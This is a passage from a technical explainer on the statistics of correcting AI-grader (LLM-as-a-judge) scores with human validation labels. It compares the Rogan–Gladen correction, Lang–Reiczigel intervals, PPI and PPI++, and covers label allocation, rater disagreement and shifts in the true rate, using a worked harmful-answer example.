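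Lee and colleagues give a larger figure. For a grader with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, a raw score of 0.3 and unlimited graded outputs, they say an interval shorter than 0.1 requires about 200 labels, half of them positive. This figure is a poor guide to other cases because 0.3 is the raw score such a grader would give a model with no positive outputs. The corrected estimate is therefore zero, and the formula cuts off the part of the interval below zero. Even with this cut-off, their formula gives an interval from 0 to about 0.13 for 100 labels of each kind. Without it, the interval would be about 0.31 wide.

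A developer can get a more useful number by solving the variance formula for the number of human labels needed to reach a target interval. In the example, an interval of 10 to 20% requires a standard error of 0.0255. That takes about 700 randomly drawn labels with 2,000 graded outputs, or about 470 with unlimited graded outputs. The original 200 human labels already give that interval on their own, so with this grader, an estimator that also uses the labels' direct evidence about the rate of harm is a better choice.

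Graders with more than two possible verdicts need even more labels. A six-category grader has 30 error rates to estimate, because it can mistake each true category for any of the other five. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-point scale with 200 labels and found that the corrected counts in the two middle categories varied more than three times as much as the raw counts. They suggest merging rare categories or assuming some structure in the errors, such as the grader seldom being off by more than one step.

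### Dividing labels between positives and negatives

Sensitivity and specificity do not contribute equally to the final error, so an equal number of positive and negative labels is rarely the best division. Lee and colleagues propose this rule, where m0 and m1 are the numbers of truly negative and truly positive outputs in the validation set:

m0 ≈ (1/p − 1)√κ · m1, where κ = (1 − q0)/(1 − q1)

The rule comes from choosing m0 and m1 to minimise the variance for a fixed total number of labels. The term (1/p − 1) gives more labels to the more common kind of output, whose error rate affects the score more. The term √κ gives more labels to the kind on which the grader errs more often, because high error rates are harder to estimate precisely than rates close to zero.

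For the running example, κ is 0.2/0.1 = 2 and the rule gives m0 ≈ 3.2m1, or 153 harmless answers and 47 harmful ones.

| Division of 200 labels | Harmless | Harmful | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 0.051 |
| Lee and colleagues' rule | 153 | 47 | 0.043 |
| Random draw | 170 | 30 | 0.042 |
| Exact optimum | 177 | 23 | 0.042 |

The rule clearly beats an equal division, but in this example an ordinary random draw does slightly better than the rule. Lee and colleagues derive the rule for graders whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, so that the raw score is close enough to the true rate to be used in its place. In the example the raw score is twice the true rate, so following the rule puts too many harmful answers in the sample.

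The rule requires q0 and q1, which the labels are supposed to measure, so Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot of, for example, ten positive and ten negative outputs. They add one success and one failure to each count so that a pilot without errors does not lead to a division by zero. If the grader passes 8 of 10 harmless answers and flags 9 of 10 harmful ones, the estimates of q0 and q1 are 9/12 and 10/12, κ is 1.5, and the rule allocates 147 labels to harmless answers and 53 to harmful ones. If the grader had flagged all ten harmful answers, the rule would have allocated 160 and 40. Pilots this small are noisy, but the noise hardly matters because the standard error changes only from 0.044 to 0.042 between those two divisions.

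A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows whether an answer is harmful until someone has labelled it. If 15% of answers are harmful, finding 47 harmful ones means labelling about 313. The rule is practical when a developer already has labelled answers or can produce answers known to be harmful or harmless. Those answers must still resemble the ones under study, or the grader's error rates on them will differ.

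Choosing outputs by their true label in this way does not distort sensitivity or specificity, whereas choosing them by the grader's verdict does. However, the share of positives in the validation set no longer reflects θ. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true rate was 0.5 in the evaluation set and ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 in the validation set. The correction based on error rates stayed unbiased, but estimates from the human labels alone and from standard prediction-powered inference became biased. A developer who plans to use either of those two methods needs to draw the validation set at random or weight it by known selection probabilities.

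### Labelling more where the grader is unsure

The earlier set of 100 flagged and 100 passed answers was a simple case of *stratified* labelling, in which the developer divides the outputs into groups and draws a chosen number from each. Once the analysis includes the right weights, this can be better than a plain random draw. The true rate is the share of flagged answers times the rate of harm among them, plus the same product for passed answers:

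θ = 0.305 × 0.44 + 0.695 × 0.02 = 0.148

The rate of harm is harder to estimate among flagged answers, where it is close to a half, than among passed answers, where it is close to zero. It therefore helps to label more of the flagged answers. The best split of 200 labels is about 120 flagged answers and 80 passed ones, which gives a standard error of about 0.018, compared with 0.022 if the developer chooses the 200 answers at random and combines the labels in the same way. But only one or two of the 80 passed answers would be harmful, so an ordinary confidence interval would be unreliable.

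Fisch and colleagues worked out the general version. They divided outputs into ten groups by the grader's score and corrected the grader separately in each group, with its own weight λ. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to its size times the spread of the gap between the human label and the weighted grader score. They didn't know that spread in advance, so they estimated it from the grader's confidence. Misleading confidence makes the interval wider than it could have been, but the interval remains valid in large samples.

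On Seahorse, a collection of machine-written summaries in several languages, 300 labels chosen this way gave about the same precision as 600 labels without a grader. Only part of that saving comes from the stratification; the rest comes from the grader. On a question-answering dataset, the unstratified method made intervals about 20% shorter than human labels alone, and stratifying increased that reduction to about 30% at best. The graders were specially trained models from before 2024, so the exact gains probably don't carry over to current graders. In simulations where the grader behaved the same way in every group, stratifying neither helped nor hurt.

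*Active labelling* gives each output its own probability of going to a human. In the method of Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, the estimate is an average with one term per output. If no human sees the output, the term is the grader's rating G. If a human rates it H, the term is:

G + (H − G)/π

where π is the probability that the output would go to a human. Dividing by π makes each human label stand for the similar outputs that nobody labelled, as the weights did earlier. The variance is smallest when π is proportional to the typical size of the grader's error on that kind of output, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, flagged answers should be about 3.4 times as likely as passed ones to go to a human. The developer must not let π fall too close to zero, because an answer with a 2% chance of selection counts fifty times if a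 human does happen to label it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also take costs into account. If every output has the same chance of going to a human, the best chance is:

π = √[(cost of a grader's rating/cost of a human label) × E/(V − E)]

Here V is the variance of the human labels and E is the average squared gap between human and grader ratings. When E is close to V or larger, the grader is not worth using and people should label everything. The example's grader would not be worth using if the developer counted a flag as one and a pass as zero, because E would be 0.185 and V is only 0.1275. If the developer instead uses the estimated chance of harm (0.44 for a flagged answer and 0.02 for a passed one), E falls to 0.09. If human labels cost 100 times as much as the grader's, the best rate is then about 15%. Angelopoulos and colleagues rescale their graders' ratings in a similar way before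 using them.

Active labelling needed only about 40% of the budget of labelling everything to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts, with a typical error of five points. This figure should be treated with caution because the expensive labels came from another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the small model used as the grader had been trained to predict them. Angelopoulos and colleagues had also used data from other model comparisons to set the probability of labelling each answer. The gain was smaller when they first had to learn these probabilities from 200 fully labelled examples. On a question-answering task with real human labels, active labelling was only slightly better than labelling at a fixed random rate, since the grader's stated uncertainty varied little between answers. A fixed rate is a sensible place to start because it is much easier to run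 and beat labelling everything in all their experiments.

### When people disagree about the label

When harm is uncommon, even a few labelling mistakes have a large effect. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 5% of harmless answers as harmful, at random. Among the 170 harmless answers in the example, this adds eight or nine false cases to the 30 real ones. The grader correctly passes most of the false cases, but the developer counts these correct passes as misses. Measured sensitivity falls from 0.90 to about 0.75, and the corrected rate rises from 15% to 19%. Having three people label each answer and taking the majority verdict would cut the 5% error rate to 0.7%, if their mistakes are independent.

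Often, though, people disagree because they see the matter differently. Researchers from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied whether it is better to have many items with few raters each or fewer items with many raters each (Korn and Welty, 2026, *Building better AI benchmarks*). They built a simulator from datasets such as one in which 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked how reliably each combination detected a real difference between two models. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten.

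The total number of ratings need not be large. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) reports that for every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one way of scoring the models. The smallest adequate design almost always had more than ten raters per item, so 1,000 ratings would cover fewer than 100 items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) similarly finds that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures.

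Not every validation set needs ten people per answer. Korn and Welty found that more items generally help more than extra raters when the aim is to match the majority verdict, and that extra raters matter most when the aim is to capture the whole range of opinion. The running example has the first aim, because the goal is to find the share of answers people would mark harmful. Two or three labellers per answer would catch most slips, and after that the money is probably better spent on labelling new answers. Korn and Welty compared models with each other and did not estimate a grader's error rates, so their numbers are only a rough guide here.

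A strict labeller is strict on every answer, so 200 labels from one person reveal less about how people in general would label than 200 labels from twenty people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) extends the simulations to include such habits. With these included, the best number of raters per item for the chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100 for one measure of error. Giving separate batches of items to separate groups of raters also increased the variance. A developer should therefore spread the answers across several labellers, record who labelled each one, and have more than one person label some of them.

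Some answers have no single correct label, because the instructions allow more than one reasonable reading. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. A labeller who thinks both "harmful" and "harmless" are defensible still has to pick one. If people tend to settle such cases one way and the grader the other, the developer will record errors where both verdicts were reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested five commercial language models as graders of toxic comments. The grader that the usual method ranked best performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for indeterminacy. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting labellers select every label they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and clearly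 instructing them to use it when both apply.

Such labels would also show the developer how much the result depends on borderline cases. Suppose that 12 of the 30 harmful answers and 8 of the 170 harmless ones could reasonably have been given the other label. The share of harmful answers among the 200 would be 9% if all the borderline cases counted as harmless and 19% if they all counted as harmful. A clearer definition of harm might narrow that range, but labelling more answers would not. Until there is a clearer definition, the developer can report both figures.

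## Correcting a score with the grader's estimated error rates

Once the labels are in, the most direct way to use them is the formula that turned a raw score of 30.5% into an estimate of 15%. It comes from disease screening. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have the disease, and gave the adjustment. Statisticians now call it the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

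θ̂ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

In the running example, the grader would flag 20% of answers if none were harmful and 90% if all were. The raw score of 30.5% is 10.5 points above the bottom of that 70-point range, so the corrected score is 10.5/70, or 15%.

A worked example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on a few validation labels. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% if that person had tested negative, and below zero if one more had tested positive. Its standard error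 is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

The plain delta-method interval treats a grader that makes no mistakes on the validation set as perfect. In 2014 Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published an interval that avoids this problem, and Lee and colleagues adopted it for AI evaluations. The calculation of a 95% interval for the running example goes as follows.

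1. Add one success and one failure to each validation count. Specificity changes from 136/170 to 137/172, or 0.797, and sensitivity from 27/30 to 28/32, or 0.875. The raw score gets about 1.92 of each (half of 1.96²), which barely changes it.
2. Recalculate the true rate from the adjusted figures. This gives 0.152.
3. Shift the centre by 2 × 1.96² × [θq1(1 − q1)/m1 − (1 − θ)q0(1 − q0)/m0], using the adjusted figures throughout. The shift is downward when the specificity term is larger, as it is here, and comes to −0.002.
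4. Calculate the standard error from the usual variance formula with the adjusted figures. It is 0.044, so the interval extends 0.086 to each side of 0.150.
5. Cut off anything below 0 or above 1. Here there is nothing to cut.

The result is 0.064 to 0.235, almost the same as the plain interval of 0.068 to 0.232. The adjustments make little difference with 200 labels and 37 grading mistakes among them, but a large difference if people label only 30 answers, 4 harmful and 26 harmless, and the grader gets all of them right.

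| Validation set | Raw score | Plain interval | Lang–Reiczigel interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels, 37 mistakes | 30.5% | 6.8% to 23.2% | 6.4% to 23.5% |
| 30 labels, no mistakes | 5.0% | 4.0% to 6.0% | 0% to 9.9% |

In the second case the plain interval is just the raw-score interval, as though 30 correct verdicts had proved the grader infallible.

Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested several intervals on about a million simulated data sets, with sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 1. Three older methods that treat the error rates as known fell well short of 95% coverage. The Lang–Reiczigel interval came close to 95% and was slightly conservative. A Bayesian interval did about as well and was slightly shorter. Rogan and Gladen's interval also did badly, which is surprising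 because the plain interval comes close to Lang and Reiczigel's in the running example. Flor and colleagues attribute this to its normal approximation.

Step 5 can hide a serious problem. The error rates measured for the MLCommons grader implied a true rate of about −42%. Even if only 100 of the labelled answers had been safe, the whole interval would lie below zero, so cutting it off at 0 would give an estimate of 0 with an interval from 0 to 0. That would look perfectly precise even though the error rates plainly don't fit the data. An evaluator should therefore look at the estimate before cutting it off. Impossible estimates can arise by chance alone, as they did in about 4% of the simulated data sets, but when one appears, Flor and colleagues advise against correcting the score until someone has checked that the error rates apply.

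The formula also fails when a grader flags nothing, because with p = 0 the estimate cannot be above zero, whatever the error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines graders of deployed transaction agents, describes a batch in which the grader flagged nothing but human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

### Coverage in simulations and on Chatbot Arena

In the simulation by Lee and colleagues described earlier, the raw interval almost never contained the true rate, mostly because the raw score was biased rather than because the interval ignored uncertainty about the grader. At a true rate of 0.10, the raw score centres on 0.36, which is 17 standard errors too high, and no plausible widening of the interval would make it include the true rate. At a true rate of 0.75, wrong flags and misses cancel, so the raw interval has its full 95% coverage even though it makes no allowance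 for the grader.

Even after the score is corrected for bias, an interval that treats the grader's estimated error rates as exact is too narrow. At a true rate of 0.5, with the simulation's 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels, such an interval would contain the true rate only about 67% of the time. Leaving the score uncorrected is much worse.

Lee and colleagues got similar results with other combinations of 0.7 and 0.9 for sensitivity and specificity, and with 500 labels. All these simulations gave the grader the same error rates in both data sets, so they test the correction's arithmetic but not its assumption that the rates match.

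Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The true rate here is a model's win rate, and a "positive" is a vote for that model. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, they split the votes at random 100 times, using 10% to estimate the error rates and 90% as the evaluation set. Coverage for the six models ranged from 95% to 99%. The splits came from the same votes that defined the true win rate, so the scores varied less than the formula predicts, which probably explains why coverage was sometimes too high. A random split also guarantees that the grader's error rates match between the two sets.

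The intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate GPT-4's true win rate of 0.850 from Claude-v1's 0.786.

### When correction makes the estimate worse

Dividing by J removes the bias but magnifies every sampling error. In this table, the true rate and sample sizes are the same as in the running example, but the grader gets steadily worse.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Standard error | Plain 95% interval, cut off at 0 |
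|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.042 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 0 to 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.370 | 0 to 0.87 |

Even the last row is too optimistic. The estimate of J would have a standard error of about 0.1 there, so it would be negative in roughly one study in seven, and a higher raw score would then give a lower corrected score. Fiedler saw something close to this with Gemma 3's biology answers, where the corrected intervals covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

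Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect a grader with a low J. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a grader that accepts nearly everything will look accurate when most answers are correct. Suppose 90% of answers are correct, and the grader accepts 98% of those and 80% of the wrong ones. It is right about 90% of the time, but its J is 0.18.

A correction can make an estimate worse even when J is fairly high. The usual measure of an estimate's overall quality is its *mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the truth, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Correcting lowers the squared bias but raises the variance. According to Fiedler, Matthias Greiner showed in 2003 that the mean squared error can increase as a result.

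Correction helps in the running example, where the raw score is 15.5 points too high and the corrected estimate is typically off by about 4. But if the true rate were 60%, the same grader would give a raw score of about 62%, typically off by 2.3 points once sampling error is included, while the corrected estimate would typically be off by 3.8. With these sample sizes, correction makes the estimate worse on average whenever the true rate is between about 54% and 78%.

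This doesn't justify reporting the raw score with its usual error bar. At a true rate of 60%, the raw 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 55% of the time, because a bias of two points is large compared with the interval's width. The evaluator also can't tell whether the true rate is in the favourable range without estimating it, which requires the labels and the correction anyway.

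Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off when they ranked the six Chatbot Arena models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, raw scores put all six in the right order in none of 100 splits, and corrected scores did so in 37. With GPT-4.1, raw scores got the order right in 86 splits and corrected scores in only 46, since the raw ranking was already good and the correction mainly added noise. When they used 40% of the votes for validation instead of 10%, corrected scores got the order right in 75 splits and raw scores in 61.

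### Corrected scores against human labels alone

An evaluator with m human labels could skip the grader and report the share that people marked positive. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than that. With unlimited graded outputs and a large random validation set, it requires:

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)q0(1 − q0) + θq1(1 − q1)]/J²

Dividing the left side by m gives the variance of the human labels alone, and dividing the right side by m gives the variance of the corrected score. In the running example the left side is 0.128 and the right side is 0.305, so the corrected score has more than twice the variance of the human labels alone. The corrected score would not have the lower variance at any true rate. At best, when the true rate is 57%, the two variances are equal.

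If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85.4% when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. This threshold rises to about 91% at a true rate of 15% and about 99% at 1%, so it is hard to meet in evaluations of uncommon behaviour.

Lee and colleagues checked seven graders on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B, and none met the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 and other stronger graders came closer than weaker ones. GPT-4.1-mini, which failed on Chatbot Arena, met the condition on AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences, when the task was to estimate GPT-4's win rate. Whether a grader meets the condition therefore depends on the task as well as the grader. Newer models might meet it on both, but a single user's vote depends partly on taste, which limits how well any grader can predict it.

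A grader that fails this test can still be useful, because Chen and colleagues found that estimators are more precise when they also use the labels' direct evidence about θ.

### When the true rate changes

The estimator's main advantage is that the validation set and the evaluation set can have different true rates. Suppose the grader in the running example had been validated on an older model whose answers were harmful half the time. It would have flagged 55% of that model's answers. The new model has a true rate of 15% and a raw score of 30.5%, and the evaluator has no human labels for it.

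| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human labels that are positive | The true rate | 50% |
| Chance of harm given each verdict | How often flagged and passed answers are harmful | 33% |
| Raw score plus the average human–grader gap | The average gap | 25.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 15% |

Only the last is right. Of the older model's flagged answers, 82% were harmful, but only 44% of the new model's are, because more of its answers are harmless and these make up a larger share of those flagged. The grader still flags harmless answers at the same rate. Lee and colleagues argue that such shifts are common because labelled sets stay fixed while new data keep arriving.

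The argument assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same when the true rate changes. In practice, the true rate usually changes because something such as the model, the prompts or the attacks changed, and any of those can affect how hard the answers are to grade. In Fiedler's biology tests, where J differed so much between the two models, error rates from one would have been badly wrong for the other. Such a mismatch can even reverse which of two models appears better.

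In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) measured a grader's error rates on two sets of answers that differed in difficulty. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and a grader built from rules and a language model flagged answers that made unsupported claims. Crayton checked the grader against another language model, Mistral Large 3, rather than against people. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the grader caught 97% of the answers with unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. In a set of 550 answers deliberately weighted towards difficult cases, it caught only 66% and wrongly flagged 14%.

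Correcting the balanced sample's raw score with error rates from the difficult set would have made it less accurate. The raw score was 48%, and the true rate according to the reference labels was 43%. The corrected score would have been 66%, increasing the error from 5 points to 23.

Prompt wording may matter too. Across Crayton's six prompt conditions, the share of acceptable answers that the grader wrongly flagged ranged from 1 in 38 to 7 in 21. With so few answers per condition, some of that spread is chance, and a test did not rule out equal rates (p = 0.11).

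If the evaluator knows what changes the error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for each group, such as short and long answers, correcting within each group and averaging the results by group size. The earlier grader wrongly flags 10% of short harmless answers and 30% of long ones. If a new model wrote only long answers and had a raw score of 39%, correcting with the pooled specificity of 0.8 would give an estimate of 27%, while using the specificity for long answers would give the correct 15%. But the standard error would rise from 0.042 to about 0.075, because only half of the 200 labels are for long answers and the grader's J is lower on them.

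Crayton tried correcting the score separately for each prompt, with 48 labels per prompt. One prompt contained an emphatic claim that the invented thing was real and an instruction to answer without hedging. Under that prompt, the raw score was 51%, the reference rate was 47% and the corrected estimate was 40%, with an interval from 24% to 52%. Under a neutral prompt, the raw score was already within half a point of the reference rate, and the correction moved it almost three points away. Both intervals contained the reference rate, but both corrected estimates were further from it than the raw scores were.

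A large evaluation set does not make it safer to assume that the grader's error rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether points made by different reviewers were similar, and applied error rates measured on 164 labelled pairs to 65,704 pairs. The study lists this assumption as a limitation. Its interval accounts for chance variation in the 164 labels, but not for the possibility that the other pairs were harder to judge.

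### More than two verdicts

The same correction works for grades or categories. The analyst replaces sensitivity and specificity with a matrix, M, in which each column gives the probability of each verdict for one true category. The raw shares equal M times the true shares, so multiplying the raw shares by the inverse of M recovers the true shares. With two categories, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula.

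In the six-category simulation by Lee and colleagues, 1,000 items received grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and the grader tended to avoid the extremes. For "weak accept", with 250 true cases, the grader's raw count averaged 312 and the corrected count 264. For "weak reject", with 300 true cases, the raw count averaged 322 and the corrected count 280, so the correction replaced an overcount with an undercount of about the same size. These averages cover only ten repetitions. Judging by their standard errors, the corrected count would typically vary by about 37 in a single study. That is still less than the raw count's bias of 62 for "weak accept", but for "weak reject" the raw count would usually be closer to the truth.

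## Correcting a score with the gap between human and grader labels

A simpler method than error-rate correction (the Rogan–Gladen formula) compares the grader's average with the human average on the same answers and subtracts the difference from the raw score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this idea as a general way to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions, and researchers call it *PPI* after the title:

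θ̂ = p − (average of the grader's verdict minus the human label, over the validation set)

In the running example, the grader flagged 61 of the 200 labelled answers as harmful and people flagged 30, so the grader overcounts by 31 in 200, or 15.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the raw score of 30.5% gives 15%.

The raw score and the average gap come from separate outputs, so their variances add:

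Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the gap)/m

The gap is 1 for each of the 34 false flags, −1 for each of the 3 misses and 0 for the other 163 answers, so its variance is 0.161. Dividing this by 200, adding the raw score's variance of 0.0001 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.030. This is smaller than the 0.042 from error-rate correction but larger than the 0.025 from the 200 human labels alone.

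PPI does worse here than using the human labels alone because the gap varies more than the labels do. The labels have a variance of only 0.128, since most answers are harmless. The grader's false flags add more noise than its correct verdicts remove. The original paper includes similar cases. In one, PPI needed 40 labels to detect deforestation when its predictions came from a weak model, while 35 were enough without the predictions. In another, with only 1,000 machine-scored items, PPI needed 869 labels and the usual method needed 652.

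### Giving the grader a weight

PPI++ avoids this problem by choosing how much to trust the grader. Let h be the share of validation answers that people marked positive, and p_v the share that the grader flagged. The estimate is:

θ̂ = h + λ(p − p_v)

The formula gives the human average when λ = 0 and plain PPI when λ = 1. It gives error-rate correction when λ = 1/J, which is 1.43 in the example. All these methods start from the human average and differ only in how far they move it when the grader flags a different share of the two sets.

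Suppose the grader had by chance flagged 33% of the validation answers, compared with 30.5% of the evaluation set. The validation set would then probably contain slightly too many harmful answers, so the human average would need to come down. Error-rate correction would lower it by 3.6 points and PPI by 2.5, but both corrections are too large. People marked 44% of flagged answers as harmful and 2% of passed ones, so 2.5 points of extra flags suggest only about one point of extra harmful answers.

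The weight that minimises the variance is:

λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)(1 + m/n)]

This is 0.38 in the example. The term 1 + m/n lowers the weight slightly because the evaluation set's share of flags is estimated from a sample. If the grader is useless, J and λ are both zero, which leaves the human average unchanged. A grader that is more likely to flag answers that shouldn't be flagged than answers that should gets a negative weight and can still help.

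| Method | Weight on the grader | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 1.43 | 0.042 | 0.068 to 0.232 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.030 | 0.091 to 0.209 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.025 | 0.101 to 0.199 |
| PPI++ | 0.38 | 0.022 | 0.108 to 0.192 |

The variance depends only on how far the weight is from 0.38, so any weight between 0 and 0.77 gives a lower variance than the human labels alone. The two corrections use weights of 1 and 1.43, which fall outside that range. Their intervals are valid but wider than the interval from the human labels alone.

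The best weight is always below 1, and 1/J is above 1 for an imperfect grader that does better than chance. Plain PPI's weight of 1 is therefore closer to the best weight than error-rate correction's 1/J. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, PPI has the smaller variance whatever the true rate and the grader's error rates, unless the grader is perfect, in which case the variances are equal. The difference is small for good graders but becomes very large as graders get worse. The next table uses the same true rate and sample sizes as the example, for which human labels alone have a standard error of 0.025.

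| Sensitivity | Specificity | Error-rate correction | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.370 | 0.043 | 0.025 |

### The efficient estimator

An evaluator can also combine the two data sets by replacing each verdict with the chance that a person would mark the answer positive. In the example, a flag becomes 27/61, or 0.443, and a pass becomes 3/139, or 0.022. The evaluator then averages these values over all 2,200 graded answers, including the validation set. The 671 flagged answers contribute 297 and the 1,529 passed answers contribute 33, for a total of 330 out of 2,200, or 15%.

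Statisticians write the translated value as E[human label | grader label]. The full formula also adds the average difference between the human labels and these values on the validation set. For yes-or-no verdicts that difference is zero, because each value is the average human label among validation items with the same grader verdict. The estimator is called *efficient* because, in large samples, no other well-behaved estimator using the same information has a smaller variance.

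For yes-or-no verdicts, it gives the same answer as a well-tuned PPI++, because a straight line can pass through any two points and so a single slope describes the whole translation. Here the slope is 0.443 − 0.022 = 0.421. Multiplying it by 2,000/2,200, the evaluation set's share of all graded answers, gives the PPI++ weight of 0.38.

A grader that awards marks from 1 to 5 has five translated values, which need not lie on a line. For example, people may see little difference between a 1 and a 2 but a large one between a 4 and a 5. PPI++ would still apply one slope to every mark, so its interval would be wider than necessary, though still valid. Chen and colleagues simulated a grader that sorted items into three categories. When the average human scores in those categories were 1, 2 and 3, the methods were equally precise. As they raised the third average towards 9, estimating a separate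 human average for each category gave shorter intervals than PPI++, and PPI++ gave slightly shorter intervals than PPI.

### Tests on simulated and real data

For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues simulated studies of 2,000 outputs in which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. The true rate ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8. Coverage was close to or above the intended 90% for all the corrected methods. Intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, error-rate correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++, and with only about 20 labels its estimates were noticeably biased.

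They then used human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three other models. There were 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as graders, and a random 10% of the votes served as the validation set. Over 1,000 random splits, the intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Average width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 0.76 to 0.96 |
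| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ and the efficient estimator | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The intervals from error-rate correction always contained the true win rate, but only because they covered most of the range from 0 to 1. The intervals around the raw score never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of grader and model pair.

The comparison strongly favors PPI++ over the other corrections, but it gives little reason to use these graders at all. With 41 to 49 human votes alone, the ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The graders' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts could do little to narrow that interval.

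### When the true rate differs between the two sets

Lee and colleagues accept that error-rate correction can have higher variance than PPI. They still prefer it because their simulation showed that it stays unbiased when the validation and evaluation sets have different true rates, while PPI becomes biased.

If the grader's error rates stay constant, a change in the true rate changes the share of items the grader flags by J times as much. An estimate with weight λ therefore moves by λJ times the change in the true rate. Error-rate correction sets λ to 1/J, so its estimate moves by the full change. PPI sets λ to 1, so with the running example's grader its estimate moves by only 70% of the change. This is why PPI gave 25.5% instead of 15% when the labels came from an older model. PPI++ would have given about 34%, because the weight fitted to the older model's labels is 0.64.

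PPI++ gains precision by treating most of a difference in flags between two samples as noise. This is right when both are random samples from the same test, but when the samples come from different models, it makes PPI++ adjust too little for a real change. With the example's sample sizes, PPI++ loses its advantage over error-rate correction once the validation set's true rate is off by about 5 points, compared with about 10 points for plain PPI.

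Comparing the share of flags in the two sets is a useful but insensitive check. In the example, chance alone would make the shares differ by about 3.4 points, and a 5-point difference in the true rate would add only 3.5 points. So the evaluator has to rely mostly on knowing how the labels were collected.

If people labelled a random sample of the answers under test, PPI++ is the better choice and Lee and colleagues' objection doesn't apply. If they labelled an older model's answers or a deliberately balanced set, error-rate correction is safer, but only if the grader's error rates are the same on the answers under test. A fresh random sample is therefore worth paying for if the budget allows.

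### What a grader is worth in human labels

The benefit of PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human labels and the grader's verdicts. Arawjo expresses it as an *effective sample size*, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a grader:

N_eff = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here N counts every graded output, including the validation set. In the example, ρ² is 0.29, m is 200 and N is 2,200, so N_eff is 273. Grading 2,000 more answers therefore improved the estimate as much as 73 more human labels would have, and grading an unlimited number would have raised that figure only to 84.

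| ρ² | Gain with 10 graded outputs per label | Gain with unlimited graded outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |
| 0.2 | 1.22 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.57 times | 1.67 times |
| 0.5 | 1.83 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.75 times | 3.33 times |
| 0.9 | 5.5 times | 10 times |

Arawjo estimates that when ρ² is 0.4, the correction is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using from about that point and too poor to use below 0.2. The example's grader falls between the two. Even a 20% gain can be worth having if people have already labelled hundreds of answers and grading costs almost nothing, but with 30 labels it is equivalent to only six more.

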